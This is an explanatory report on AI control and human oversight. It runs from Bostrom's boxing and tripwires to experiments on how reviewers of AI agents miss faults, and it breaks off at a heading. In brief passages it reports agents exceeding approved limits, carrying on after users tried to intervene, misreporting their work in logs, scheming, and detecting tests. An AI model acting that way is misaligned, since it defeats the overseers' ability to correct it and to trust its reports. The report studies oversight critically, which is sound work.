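# Is talk of controlling AI protection or reassurance? The critics of the control framing and the researchers who defend oversight

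## What do people mean when they say AI will be kept under control?

Control of artificial intelligence (AI) means people's ability to constrain, correct or stop an AI system before or while it acts. It matters more now because companies sell general-purpose systems that write and run software, use the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of these companies aim to build systems that outperform people at most mental work. Developers, regulators and many researchers say that control and human oversight will keep such systems safe. Critics reply that this assurance calms people without protecting them, and some add that the calm is itself dangerous. Researchers who defend oversight answer that practical safeguards, though imperfect, are sensible because nobody can yet measure exactly what an advanced system can do.

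People in this debate often use "control" to mean different things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on losing control of AI and finds that even works that treat the subject at length seldom establish what control is, or what exactly people would lose. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI still ask developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing it.

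### Bostrom's distinction

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which considers AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Bostrom treated its safety as a problem of delegation. A sponsor wants the engineers it hires to carry out its wishes, and the engineers want the AI to carry out theirs. Bostrom argued that ordinary management can deal with the engineers, but that watching the AI's behaviour would not be enough, because a capable system with harmful aims could behave well until it was powerful enough to pursue them.

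One remedy is to shape the AI's goals, which Bostrom called motivation selection. According to *Motivation selection method*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the methods include specifying the goals directly and "domesticity", which means giving the system only modest ambitions. The alternative is capability control, which limits what the AI can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists the main techniques. Developers can "box" the AI by reducing its contact with the outside world, though an AI with no contact at all would be useless. They can arrange its surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest, or "stunt" it by withholding abilities and information. They can also set tripwires, which are tests that run without the AI's knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary.

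Bostrom held that developers must have one kind of method or the other in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the AI could hold a decisive advantage over humans, according to a summary of his argument from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The reading-group post adds a reservation about capability control that has persisted ever since. Boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to hold a superintelligence back without giving anyone a safe way to use it fully, and meanwhile a less careful developer may build an unconstrained one. The post also says this may be too pessimistic, since a constrained AI might do useful work and help people reach a more stable position.

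*What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, traces today's split between "alignment" and "control" to Bostrom's pair. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. In practice, most alignment work aims only at making AI behave as intended, because nobody understands well what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by scientists from many countries. Bostrom's worry about behaviour therefore still applies, since a system that behaves well in a test may be aligned, or it may be misaligned and have had no opportunity to act differently.

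The change of names caused some confusion. Bostrom's "control problem" covered both remedies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book is subtitled *AI and the Problem of Control*, but Chin and colleagues point out that its central concern is what most researchers would now call alignment.

### Three uses of one word

In everyday speech, people who say AI is under control are promising that humans will stay in charge. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly making this promise: "We'll reprogram the AIs if we are not satisfied with their performance." Brian Clegg, who reviewed Bostrom's book, thought it paid too little attention to switching the AI off, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Both men described an outcome but said little about how to achieve it.

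Chin and colleagues come close to defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could restrain every individual machine and still lose control of something they care about, such as a reliable food supply, if AI disrupted it badly enough. Control is also relative, because one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it. A promise that "humans" will stay in charge leaves open which humans will be in charge and what they will control.

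Engineers mean something narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes control as regulating a running system, often through feedback loops, so that it operates as desired despite disturbances and uncertainty. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) say control happens either before operation, when designers set limits, or during it, when a person or program steps in. One of their examples is fuel-injector pumps, which work too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers set limits beforehand and build in the enforcement. This works because engineers know the system and get enough feedback from it. Manheim and Homewood think engineers cannot design controls that limit failure where the context changes or nobody has bounded what the system may do.

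AI control, as the name of a research programme, is work on safeguards meant to hold even if a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) is misaligned and tries to defeat them. This differs from ordinary engineering because a capable model might act on information about its own safeguards, whereas a gust of wind that pushes an aircraft off course does not adapt to the autopilot. *The Singapore Consensus* accordingly distinguishes the control of such systems from "conventional" monitoring, which developers can add to almost any AI product.

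Evidence for control in one of these senses does not carry over to the next. Suppose a company uses a filter to block its chatbot's harmful answers. It has control in the engineer's sense over a known class of faults. It would have to test separately whether the filter would hold against a model that was trying to get past it. Even if the filter passed both tests, the public would learn little from that about who will be in charge of the economy in ten years. Much of the suspicion that talk of control is mere reassurance begins when a listener hears the broad promise but the speaker has evidence only for the filter.

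### Oversight and control

Official texts use the term "human oversight" at least as often as "control", and people often use the two interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood list the European Union's AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and the OECD's AI principles among the documents that rely on such language. To separate the terms, they draw on the management literature, where control is the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight is watching what others do without doing it oneself. Applied to AI, control is meant to prevent failures. Oversight, which works mainly after the event or at the level of policy, is meant to find and correct failures and give people reasons to avoid more.

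On a factory line, guards and speed limits in the machines are a form of control because they prevent some faults. A quality inspector at the end of the line provides oversight by examining what the machines have made and rejecting bad items. Manheim and Homewood use a similar example to show that the boundary between control and oversight also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the factory's managers treat the machines and the inspector as one system, the inspector is part of how that system controls its output. The managers can document the inspector's role either way, but they should be able to explain what the inspector is for and how the inspector does the job.

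Oversight prevents harm only when it is joined to control, a point Manheim and Homewood make about any oversight that claims to be preventive. A factory inspector who can't reject items or stop the line can still report every faulty item accurately, but can't keep it from leaving the building. Similarly, anomaly alarms and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail before its release) protect people only if someone can act on the findings.

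"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve, or can override, what a system does. Depending on the design, that person may make a real decision or may supply what Manheim and Homewood call a "veneer" of oversight on an automated process.

### Loss of control, and the tools for judging it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives the most widely cited definition of loss of control. The term covers only scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In the active form, the systems undermine the measures people use to oversee them. In the passive form, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their own control wears away, without any system resisting them.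 A small example would be an office that has left its judgements to AI for so long that nobody there can make them any more.

According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control would require three things together: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to do so, and a setting that gives them enough access and permissions. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others take seriously the possibility that they could end in human extinction.

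This is a high bar, so people sometimes mean different things by "losing control". If an AI agent (a system that acts on its own through software tools) breaks out of its permitted limits and engineers then shut it down, they lost control of it in the everyday sense, but not under this definition, because they regained control at bearable cost. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, records that leading developers have reported agents exceeding their approved limits, and that a United Nations panel called such events an early warning of loss of human control. In August 2026 *The Singapore Consensus* repeated the judgement that current capabilities were insufficient for loss of control in this stricter sense, but noted growing evidence of the relevant abilities.

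Researchers who study the active form worry most about scheming, in which a model deliberately hides aims that conflict with those of its developers. "Deliberately" need not imply a conscious mind. Bengio and colleagues define deception and related behaviours by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and make no assumption about whether it has experiences. Developers already test models for concealed, goal-directed behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

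A capability assessment tests what a model can do, whatever its aims, and therefore what it could do if it misbehaved. Many companies tie their precautions to the results, committing, for instance, to stronger security and closer monitoring if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. A safety case is a written argument, based on the collected evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer or regulator can use it to decide about release. The argument can rest on alignment, on control, or on evidence that the model is too weak to do serious damage. The last kind of argument depends entirely on the capability assessment, which has become harder to trust now that models can often detect that they are being tested.

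### From a side interest to company policy

Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues set out the AI control programme in 2023, when the leading companies presented their safety work mainly as alignment. OpenAI had a Superalignment team, which it dissolved in 2024 along with its AGI Readiness team. The company says that alignment work is now done across the whole organisation. Anthropic has an Alignment Science team, and Transformer reports that the team lists AI control as one of seven core areas. By 2026 AI control had its own conference in Berkeley.

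The programme is appealing because it can be used before alignment succeeds. Its proponents hope to control AI for now while work on alignment continues, and to have aligned systems ready by the time models become too capable to control. *Transformer* also notes the programme's bleak underlying assumption that companies will deploy ever more capable models whether or not anyone has aligned them.

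Official company policies changed over the same years. Most large developers now publish frameworks that name the severe risks they watch for and how they will respond. Chin and colleagues list several developers that have addressed loss of control. Naver, the South Korean internet company, did so in 2024 and promised to review its models' capabilities periodically. In 2025 Google DeepMind wrote about models that might undermine human control, and xAI made loss of control one of its two main categories of risk. Meta changed its position most clearly. Bengio and colleagues tabulate an earlier version of its framework, which covered cybersecurity and biological risks. Its 2026 policy adds loss of control and addresses the company's own ability to understand and oversee its systems.

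A policy can name a danger without providing a safeguard against it. xAI, for example, measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but measurement by itself does not restrain a system. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still called AI control a nascent field. Six months later, *The Singapore Consensus* found conventional monitoring and intervention "nearly ubiquitous" among the most advanced systems, though with varying rigour. On methods for systems that might resist, it described research in progress and warned against "safetywashing", which means presenting work as safety work when it adds little or no safety.

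### Who makes the charge

The four groups who say that talk of control is a comfort have little else in common, and they do not all mean the same thing by control. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have had doubts about the role of the person in the loop since at least the 1980s. Sociologists study the organisations around that person, and how a procedure can survive because it reassures the people who run it. Critics of the AI industry look at the public promise of control and at the companies that benefit when people believe it. The fourth group is made up of AI safety researchers who work on alignment and expect superintelligence. Many of them accept that control may work on the models of the next few years, but they fear that this success will persuade people to build systems on which it fails.

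## What does it mean to call a safety story comfort, and how could anyone tell?

People who call talk of AI control a comfort may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The psychological claim is that people believe someone can control AI because the belief relieves their anxiety. Experiments could support or undermine this. The institutional claim is that organisations write plans and commission audits that make them look competent without making them more competent. To check this, a researcher has to compare what an organisation promised with what it could do. The causal claim is that reassurance increases the danger because people who feel protected take fewer precautions or larger risks. Testing this requires comparing people who heard the reassurance with similar people who didn't.

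A critic can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a plan may offer no protection even if nobody was anxious, and an anxious person may take comfort in a safeguard that works.

### Belief in control and relief from anxiety

Psychologists have studied false beliefs about control since the 1970s, often with lotteries. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds justify. Langer predicted that people would fall into it when a game of chance had features typical of games of skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity or active involvement.

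*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes an experiment by Langer in which office workers could buy a lottery ticket for a dollar. Each ticket was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, and the experimenter handed cards to another 26. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and let each person name a price. Those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

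The other experiment varied how involved people were. Some participants learned their three lottery numbers over successive days, while others learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, all of them could exchange their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Among those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 per cent kept the original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The illusion could therefore lead people to turn down a better chance of winning.

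Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect of choice. According to a blog post, *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), Kühberger and colleagues reported in 1995 that all four of their attempts to replicate Langer's findings and those of a related study had failed. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) then ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. They pointed out that Langer's office workers might have asked for more money because they liked the player on the card, or because they dreaded selling a ticket that later won. In the first nine experiments, people who picked their own lottery numbers or chocolates expected no better result than people who had no choice. A difference did appear in some later experiments, where a prize was hidden in one of several boxes. But some participants had believed from the start that one box was luckier and chose it for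 that reason, so their choice reflected an illusion they already had.

Clark and Wohl find this convincing about the act of choosing alone, but they ask whether it is fair to Langer. People who play their children's birthdays in a lottery already think those numbers are special. They see choice as one of many things that can strengthen an almost magical belief that a lottery involves more than chance.

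None of this shows that a belief in control relieves anxiety, since Langer's two lottery experiments measured prices, confidence and willingness to swap. The best evidence for relief comes from a study of panic disorder that Clark and Wohl also describe. Patients breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Researchers gave them a dial and told them it could reduce the gas. The dial did nothing, yet patients who had it felt less anxious and had milder panic symptoms. So people can take comfort from control they do not have. But these patients believed in the dial because a researcher had told them it worked, so the study does not show that the need for comfort helps to produce the belief, which the psychological claim also requires.

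Kay, Gaucher, Napier and colleagues (2008), in *God and the Government*, tested that second step. According to their theory of compensatory control, people who feel they have little control over their own lives make up for it by believing more firmly that something else is in charge. In their first experiment, participants recalled a pleasant recent event over which they'd had either total control or none, and then reported how strongly they believed that God controls what happens. Those who recalled an event outside their control expressed stronger belief. The effect disappeared when the questions described God as a creator instead of a controller, which suggested that people wanted someone in charge, not religious comfort in general. In another experiment, a reduced sense of control led people to defend their social and political system more strongly. In survey data from 67 nations, lower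 personal control was also associated with more support for government control.

If the theory is right, a company's safety team or a regulator might fill the same role. However, the evidence has weakened since 2008. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019), Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the central part of the first experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. The original study had only nine people in each group, too few to reliably detect an effect of the likely size. In the larger study, recalling an event beyond one's control did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country. The Dutch results were about five times as likely if recalling such an event had no effect as if it had the predicted one, and the American results about eleven times as likely. Americans who generally felt less in control of their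 lives did believe more strongly in a controlling God, but the Dutch showed no such relation, and a correlation can't show which comes first.

Other versions of the idea have had similar trouble. Greenaway, Louis and Hornsey (2013), in *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition*, reported that people who lost control believed more in foreseeing the future, and that people led to believe in it felt more in control. Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, list several failed attempts to reproduce such effects, including seven experiments by van Elk and Lodder on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs and related topics. Bukowski and colleagues also doubt that the memory tasks isolate control, because the memories written by the high-control and low-control groups also differed in how emotional they were and in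 the part of life they concerned.

The theory may still hold in a weaker form. An earlier pooled analysis of 55 studies found a moderate effect on people's search for order in general, and a corrected version, which Hoogeveen and colleagues cite, found a smaller one. But these studies concern gods, lotteries and horoscopes, so a critic who says the public believes in AI control because it needs to is extending a disputed theory to a new subject.

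### Plans and audits that display competence

The institutional claim does not depend on anyone's inner needs. The sociologist Lee Clarke developed it after the oil tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound in March 1989 and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. His *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989) examined the contingency plan of Alyeska, which ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies and had promised to respond first to any spill in the Sound.

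The plan ran to 248 pages, perhaps two-thirds of them maps and lists of equipment. The larger of its two spill scenarios, at 8.4 million gallons, was close in size to the actual spill. The planners assumed calm seas, good visibility and weather that suited a clean-up, with gentler winds for the large spill than for the small one. They also assumed that every message would get through and every agency would know its part. On these assumptions, they predicted that crews would recover half the oil at sea and another 15 per cent from the shore, and that only 5 per cent would remain in the environment.

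On the night of the accident, the barge meant to carry the floating barriers was waiting to be replaced, and its 7,000 feet of barrier had been taken off. Reloading delayed it by ten hours. An effective response needed nearly 500,000 gallons of chemical dispersant, but only 4,000 were on hand. By the third day, 70-mile-an-hour winds had made it unsafe for boats or aircraft to reach the ship. Some people told Clarke that a quicker response might have contained the oil while the water was still calm. He doubted it, because the slick was too large for any available equipment.

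In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke recalled during the 2010 BP oil spill that he had once told a former oil worker the Alaskan plans "read like fantasy documents". This is his term for plans that promise more than officials, experts and organisations can deliver, and so can't guide anyone in an emergency. He explains that the oil industry's planners got their figures by taking assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applying them with little change to a huge spill. He says no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered even 20 per cent of the oil.

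Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) describes plans that serve organisations and the public as symbols of control and order, although they have no chance of working. Guillén (2001), in a review, thinks the book's main contribution is to show how planners borrow confidence from plans for familiar dangers. Electricity companies deal with storms all the time, so they used their storm plans as blueprints for nuclear accidents, and a danger that nobody knew how to measure began to look like an acceptable risk. A developer who trusted an ordinary chatbot filter to restrain a scheming model would be making the same mistake. As Guillén notes, Clarke doesn't say that planning is useless. He describes several disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm.

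Audits can have a similar weakness. Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* describes how auditing spread in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, from company accounts to hospitals, teaching, technology and the environment. The London School of Economics, Power's university, describes auditing's earlier role as neutrally gathering, evaluating and presenting evidence about an organisation. As auditing became a way of governing, organisations made more of their work auditable, and their internal control systems took on a public role. Power called this the "control of control", meaning that the auditor checks the organisation's system for checking itself. An audit of teaching, for example, might confirm that every department has a procedure for reviewing lectures without showing whether the students learned anything. Power argues that people expect more of audits than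 audits can deliver, and that how they produce assurance is open to question. Bogdanor's review of the book, *In checking, we trust*, found it hard to disagree with Power's conclusion that more auditing was unlikely to bring more transparency or democracy.

In his 2008 essay *The Psychology of Security*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that security is both a feeling and a reality, and that either can exist without the other. Clarke's and Power's cases both involve this distinction. Schneier calls measures that improve the feeling but do little for the reality "security theatre". In a 2007 essay, however, he defended one example, the electronic bracelets that some hospitals put on newborn babies. Abductions are very rare, so the bracelets prevent few of them, but they calm parents whose fear is far greater than the danger. On this view, reassurance is reasonable when it brings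 people's feelings closer to the facts. Reassurance about AI is hard to judge by this standard because experts disagree so widely about how large the danger is.

### Who is being comforted?

In a report on the Alaska spill, Clarke borrows a question from earlier scholars of organisations: effective for what, or for whom? It helps to ask the same about comfort, because one document can reassure several groups who know very different amounts about the safeguard.

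In Guillén's summary, planning for improbable disasters becomes a kind of rhetoric aimed at outsiders who need reassurance. Those outsiders are most obviously the public, but they can also be regulators. Alaska's environmental regulators insisted, over Alyeska's strong objections, that the company's plan include a large spill, then approved the two pages of detail it supplied. The regulators had no response plan of their own, and their commissioner said afterwards that they had put too much trust in industry.

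The people who run a system may be just as reassured. When the Coast Guard admiral Clyde Robbins heard about the spill, he said it was impossible because "we have the perfect system". Clarke thought in 2010 that governments and oil companies were staging a charade about safety, but added that they might well believe in it. Experts can be reassured too. Clarke describes how specialists in the first years of civilian nuclear power were extremely confident that it posed no important risk to the public, although they had little objective evidence. Their confidence blunted public debate about studies that questioned it.

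The evidence about AI is more impressionistic. In his essay *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Hallsworth says the phrase "human in the loop" comes up within minutes in any conversation about AI policy. He thinks it reassures the participants and lets them get on with the technical discussion. The phrase suggests a watchful, capable person, but Hallsworth complains that the European Union's AI Act does not address whether the real person will have the attention or motivation for the job. If he is right, the phrase comforts the people who write the rules. He bases this on his impression of conferences and policy discussions, and he did not measure anyone's confidence.

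It matters who is comforted because someone has to be able to correct the error. If a company's statement reassures only the public, engineers who know the safeguard's limits can still repair it or warn others. If it reassures the engineers too, there may be nobody left looking for the fault. The first case may involve deception, possibly for financial reasons, while in the second everyone can sincerely believe the statement.

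### What a motive can settle

The charge that people believe what comforts them about thinking machines is as old as the modern debate. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, lists objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot do it. Turing thought this argument too weak to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate," he wrote. He suspected that the feeling was strongest among intellectual people, because they value the power of thought most highly.

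Turing could answer in this way because there was no reason behind the objection apart from the wish. When other objectors appealed to mathematical theorems or to the nature of consciousness, he replied with arguments. Critics of AI control are in a similar position. A remark about consolation may be enough to answer an executive who offers only the hope that humans will stay in charge, but if an engineer offers test results, the critic has to address them, however much the engineer wants them to be true.

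A belief that comforts people may also be correct. The useless dial calmed the panic patients, but a working dial would probably have calmed them too, so their relief alone could not have shown an observer which kind they had. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain safeguard works. If the company would praise it 90 per cent of the time whether it worked or not, the praise should leave the observer's estimate at 50 per cent. If the company would praise a working safeguard 90 per cent of the time but a bad one only 30 per cent of the time, the praise should raise the estimate to 75 per cent. Showing that the speakers had a motive can therefore cancel the value of their praise, but it gives no reason to go below 50 per cent unless the motive also makes them less likely to build safeguards that work.

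The argument from motive can also be applied to those who make it. Believing that AI will bring disaster may make a confusing situation clear and give someone a cause and companions. Someone who says AI is all hype doesn't have to learn about it or worry about having to act. The theory of compensatory control can accommodate the first case. Stojanov and colleagues (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, note that believing in a source of control can restore a sense of order even if that source isn't benevolent, although people prefer one that doesn't threaten them. They suggest that a conspiracy theory might serve as a last resort. Bukowski and colleagues report that experiments on this point have mostly failed, so doubts about the theory weaken the charge of seeking comfort against believers in doom as much as against believers in control.

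Clarke's study is a good model because he found the plan's faults by comparing its assumptions with the weather, the equipment and the record of earlier spills, rather than by relying on motive. Many people in Alaska blamed greed, since realistic planning costs money. Clarke agreed that greed played a part, but thought it could not explain why the Coast Guard and state regulators, who earned nothing from the oil, had been just as complacent.

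### Four questions to ask of a safeguard

Anyone can examine an AI safeguard in the same way without knowing what its makers feel. The following yardstick is this report's own, though it draws on the cases above:

1. Have the people responsible stated in advance what the safeguard will catch?
2. Has anyone tested it against real failures?
3. Has anyone used it to stop something costly?
4. Would anyone notice if it failed?

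The first question is needed because a vague promise fits any outcome. Alyeska's plan does fairly well on it, since it gave percentages that Clarke could compare with events. But the percentages applied only to calm weather, and the planners gave none for a storm. A useful statement has to include the conditions under which the safeguard should work. For an AI system, those would have to include the kinds of misbehaviour covered and whether the model might be trying to avoid detection.

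Alyeska's plan fails the second question because the planners had no experience of recovering oil on that scale. Where real failures are rare or too dangerous to wait for, realistic rehearsal is the closest substitute for experience. Clarke contrasts the Alaska case with nuclear plants and airlines, whose operators and pilots train for emergencies in simulators. The rehearsal has to include things going wrong, or it will repeat the plan's assumptions.

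The third question is whether anyone has the authority to stop the work. Stopping a profitable activity costs money, so a safeguard that has never cost anyone money may have no power over people who would rather carry on. According to Clarke, a company official on the BP rig that exploded in 2010 overruled objections to a risky new drilling procedure while the rig was costing nearly a million dollars a day. Those who objected could not halt the work. A clean record is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that nothing dangerous has come up. It would then help to know who can order a stop, and whether that person has ever done so over a colleague's protest.

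Clark and Wohl's everyday example fits the fourth question. People keep pressing the "door close" button in a lift even when they know that someone has disabled it. The doors close eventually, so pressing it always seems to work. In Alaska, 12 years without a catastrophic pipeline spill may have given people the same false impression of tanker safety. Clarke contrasts this with air safety inspectors, who welcome even inaccurate accident reports because these can expose faults that nobody had thought of. When an AI monitor raises no alarm, the model may be behaving well, or the monitor may be missing its misbehaviour. The monitor's operators can find out which by planting known faults and counting how many it catches.

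A new safeguard against a disaster that has never happened can't fully pass all four tests, but its developers can state its limits, rehearse its use and plant faults for it to find. If they have done none of these things, the safeguard may still work, but outsiders have only the developers' word that it does.

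## Does a human reviewer catch what the review is meant to catch?

Developers and lawmakers who promise control over AI most often promise that a person will approve what a system does or be able to override it. In experiments, such reviewers catch some faults and miss many others, often while confident that the work is correct. How many they catch depends on their skill, how much time they have, and which of the system's actions they see. A company that says only that it keeps a human in the loop hasn't told outsiders any of these things.

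### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the jobs they could not work out how to automate. One of these jobs is to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge thought that people are badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Even a motivated person can't keep watching a display for much more than half an hour if little happens on it. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand loses the skill to do so, yet needs more skill than usual when something goes wrong. The operator also has to judge the computer's decisions, but if the designers brought it in because it decides better than people do, the operator has no good way to tell when it is mistaken.

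In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents bring the same irony to office work. Most agents ask their users for permission as they go, so a person who wanted help with a task must also check that the agent's actions are safe. Mitchell and colleagues think that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this checking wears away the abilities it requires.

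### How review wears down

Suppose a clerk has to approve the payments an AI agent makes on a company's invoices. In the first week the clerk checks each payment against the contract, and the agent is nearly always right, so checking starts to seem like wasted effort. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one described this change: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

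After some months the clerk may accept the agent's answer even when the contract points the other way. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so these figures can't predict how often doctors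 err with a real product, but they show that even experts can give up a correct judgement because of a machine's advice.

The clerk also has more to read than anyone could get through. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an agent's record of one job can include its reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose and its messages to other programs. Users who have to approve step after step develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving agents, includes cases in which the action was over before anyone could react. In 17 of the 42 cases where attempts to recover from an error had failed, the agent carried on after users had tried to intervene. Because the 42 cases include only failed recoveries, this is not a failure rate for agents in general.

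Even a reviewer with plenty of time may lack the information to judge. The agent's own account of what it did is often the easiest thing to check, and it may be wrong. In a study described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant asked an agent to order food from a restaurant's website. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the basket, but the basket contained only two. Professional programmers rely on similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some developers who use software agents treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

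Finally, a clerk who no longer compares invoices with contracts may forget how to do it. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote all their code. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking heavy use of automation to lost skill, weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance. Beginners may be worse off than experts because they may never learn the skill. But much of this evidence comes from self-reports or from other kinds of automation and AI, so it is uncertain how quickly reviewers of AI agents lose their skills.

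Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The first reply is stronger because it would still apply if agents stopped improving.

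Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers can use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries more readily than careful ones, training may produce an agent that writes more confident summaries, which reviewers would then approve even more readily. They describe this loop as possible and do not claim to have measured it.

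### What reviewers catch in experiments

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested 36 people who knew at least basic Python, a programming language. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a fault that an automatic check exposed, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a fault that the check missed. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions and that a pass did not prove the code correct.

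Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 hidden-fault tasks with usable results, and handed over faulty code in the other 43. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the automatic check, but much of it could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the fault. In five of these they looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant, and in four more they recognised the fault but did not manage to fix it.

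Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This bears on Bainbridge's worry about skill, because if using agents makes programmers worse at programming, practice with the agents may not make up for it.

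The results can't be turned into a general rate for human review. The researchers planted the faults, the tasks were short, and one participant admitted trying less hard because nothing important was at stake. The share of faults that participants fixed ranged from 8 per cent in one task to 75 per cent in another. A company would have to measure its reviewers on its own work to know their rate.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with such tools, gave it three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical trouble, the employees and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders and five of ten recipe searches wrong. On the hardest task, working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, they got ten of twelve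 answers wrong. These counts combine the agent's mistakes with the employees' failure to correct them, and the researchers had picked tasks that sometimes made the agent fail.

The researchers then designed a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Another 12 people used it and found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the old display. In an earlier test, participants who accepted a wrong answer had often justified their decision by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable. A clear account of an agent's work can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing.

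Training people to use AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of doctors who could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each worked through six invented cases. The researchers put serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one randomly chosen group, while the other group's suggestions contained none. Doctors who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

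A reviewer who catches few errors may still be useful. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of AI agents. The scientist detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors introduced by the group of agents that took on more and more of the analysis. These figures can't be compared with the programmers' catch rate, because other agents could find an error before the scientist did. The agents tended to find problems in the code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. Removing the scientist could have weakened the team's ability to catch that second kind of fault more than the percentages suggest.

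### Blame without power

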